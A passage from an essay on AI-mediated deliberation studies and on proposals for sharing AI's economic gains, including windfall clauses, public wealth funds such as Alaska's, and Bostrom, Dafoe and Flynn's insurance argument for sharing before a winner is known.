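The researchers compared the system with human mediators by randomly choosing one member of each of 75 groups to mediate, with some training and a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest advantage over beginners, since the humans were not professional mediators.

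Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a split of four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly equivalent to one such change in every five groups. Agreement did not change when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. In a separate assembly of 200 people representative of the population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

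The system gave minorities at least proportional weight. They made up 29% of the members of divided groups on average, and their views had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. This might reassure landowners who expected to be outnumbered in a discussion of land tax. But a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, points out that designers can change how much a minority counts by changing the rule that combines the rankings. The system may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Someone who controlled these details could tilt the compromise without changing anyone's opinion.

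*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection to making agreement the goal. A critic named Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. On his reading, Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without giving up their own view.

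### When participants have something at stake

Later experiments have used harder tasks, including some in which each member of a group holds a different piece of the information needed to choose correctly. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) asked 281 groups to decide where to hold a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator, while others had a human facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, or no help. Groups with the AI shared more information, but neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly affected what groups chose. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results with 138 groups choosing whom to hire. Their facilitator, which didn't know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. The share of groups that unanimously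 chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. However, everyone in those groups wanted the same thing, because they earned a bonus for finding the best candidate together.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) found that in disputes, where the parties' interests are opposed, AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where they could have stepped in, compared with 7% for human mediators. When the dispute left room for such trades, the two sides gained more in total with an AI mediator, although the study's results don't establish that the suggestions were the cause. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that AI will find bargains that people miss.

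In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided a donation budget among charities, and their decisions determined how $7,200 of real money was donated. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though there was little room for improvement because groups without one already agreed closely and the rules rewarded agreement. The facilitators did change where the money went. Under one facilitator, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without AI, apparently because facilitators kept repeating unusual proposals and made them seem more legitimate. Participants still preferred having a facilitator and felt that it included everyone, although participation did not become more balanced.

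Between April and July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran an AI-assisted process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian civil society peacebuilders (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). It produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. That much agreement is remarkable during a war, but the participants already worked for peace, and the statements committed neither government to anything.

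None of these studies gave participants power that an agreement could take away. A landowner can easily endorse a statement that "land should bear a fair share of taxation" when it has no consequences. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups that a statement with enough support will take effect, for example as a rule for dividing money participants earned in the experiment. If those who stood to lose endorsed fewer or vaguer statements, we could infer little about cabinets from the agreement found so far.

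### The windfall clause

Other proposals try to settle how to divide the gains from AI before they exist. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that AI companies sign a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous relative to the world economy.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company promises to pay nothing on its first $100 billion of profit (0.1% of world output), 1% of profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion (1% of world output), and 20% of profits above that. A company with $50 billion in profit would owe nothing, and one with $500 billion would owe $4 billion. At $2 trillion, it would owe $209 billion, enough to fund large-scale compensation.

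The clause would mainly address lost income, because the money could go to people who lost their jobs to AI. It might also reduce distrust of the companies. Directors and shareholders would have to consent first, which is easier while they are unsure whether the company will ever owe anything. If a company estimates a 1% chance of owing $209 billion, the promise has an expected cost of about $2 billion and may bring goodwill immediately.

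By the time the clause mattered, though, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could challenge the contract, move its profits into a subsidiary that never signed, or reinvest so heavily that it reported little profit. Or it could comply but give the money to causes run by its friends. OpenAI provides a partial precedent. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, so some value was still reserved for public purposes, but the cap was gone long before any investor was publicly known to have reached it. A windfall clause would be stronger than the voluntary White House accord only if outsiders had the legal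 standing and the money to enforce it.

### Public wealth funds

A government could instead own part of the AI industry and share the returns. Alaska does something similar with oil. Its Permanent Fund, created in 1976, invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982.

A fund of this kind would address lost income and give citizens a direct interest in the success of AI, which might soften some of the opposition. The payments would be small at first. If the US government held 10% of AI companies worth $5 trillion in total and earned 4% a year on its stake, it could pay each American about $60 a year. Legislators would have to consent first. The companies' owners would also have to consent, unless the government bought the shares at market price or took them by law.

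Alaska also shows how such a promise weakens. Its constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But the dividend survived, partly because several hundred thousand voters receive it and notice when it shrinks.

Officials could also steal from the fund. American prosecutors allege that officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, and a Malaysian court convicted the former prime minister Najib Razak in 2020. A less obvious danger is that a government that lives on AI dividends needs its citizens' work less, which worries Kulveit and colleagues. It would also lose money whenever it regulated the companies it owned. Paying dividends straight into citizens' accounts, under a rule that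 ministers could not change alone, would limit both problems, but it would also make the fund less attractive to the ministers who have to approve it.

### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make the most general case for spreading the gains in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They look for policies that people with very different values and interests would all have more reason to support if superintelligence were coming. One of their arguments is that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a catastrophe, so in fairness she should share the benefits if things go well.

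A second argument is that sharing provides insurance, which could appeal even to selfish elites. Nobody yet knows who will build such a system, and most people would rather have a secure share than a small chance of everything. Suppose ten groups compete for a prize of 100, and each has a one-in-ten chance of taking it all. Suppose also that each values money by its square root, so that 100 is worth only ten times as much as 1. Competing is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to each group, while an equal share of 10 is worth about 3.2, so all ten should agree to share.

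The bargain is harder when one group is ahead. If the leader thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, competing is worth 6 to it, so it will refuse any share below 36. The other nine groups could still do well by splitting the remaining 64. But if the leader becomes certain of winning, it has no selfish reason to share. Governments and companies would therefore have to agree while the outcome is still in doubt, and even then a leader that overestimates its chances might refuse.

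Bostrom and colleagues also argue that generosity becomes cheap when the world is rich enough. They calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. At 3% growth a year, 75-fold growth would take nearly 150 years, so the argument depends on AI making growth far faster. If it did, even rulers who cared very little about other people might agree to the expense. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think it is more important to ensure that those in charge are not completely indifferent to others than to make them very generous.

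Abundance would remove much of the fear of losing income but less of the fear of losing power, because a country can have only one head of government however rich it becomes. Bostrom and colleagues apply the insurance argument to power too, suggesting that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Rulers may not be typical, since many of them took large risks to gain power. A ruler who felt insecure might still accept limits on what any ruler could do with AI in exchange for guaranteed rights and a safe retirement for everyone, himself included.

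The companies and governments closest to building advanced AI would have to consent first, and they are also best able to turn the agreement to their own advantage. A leading country could promise everyone on Earth a small income and keep all decisions for itself. Bostrom and colleagues add that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites, in which case recipients could not make it pay. They share the worry that a very persuasive AI would make consent worth less, so an agreement made before such systems existed would deserve more trust than one made afterwards.
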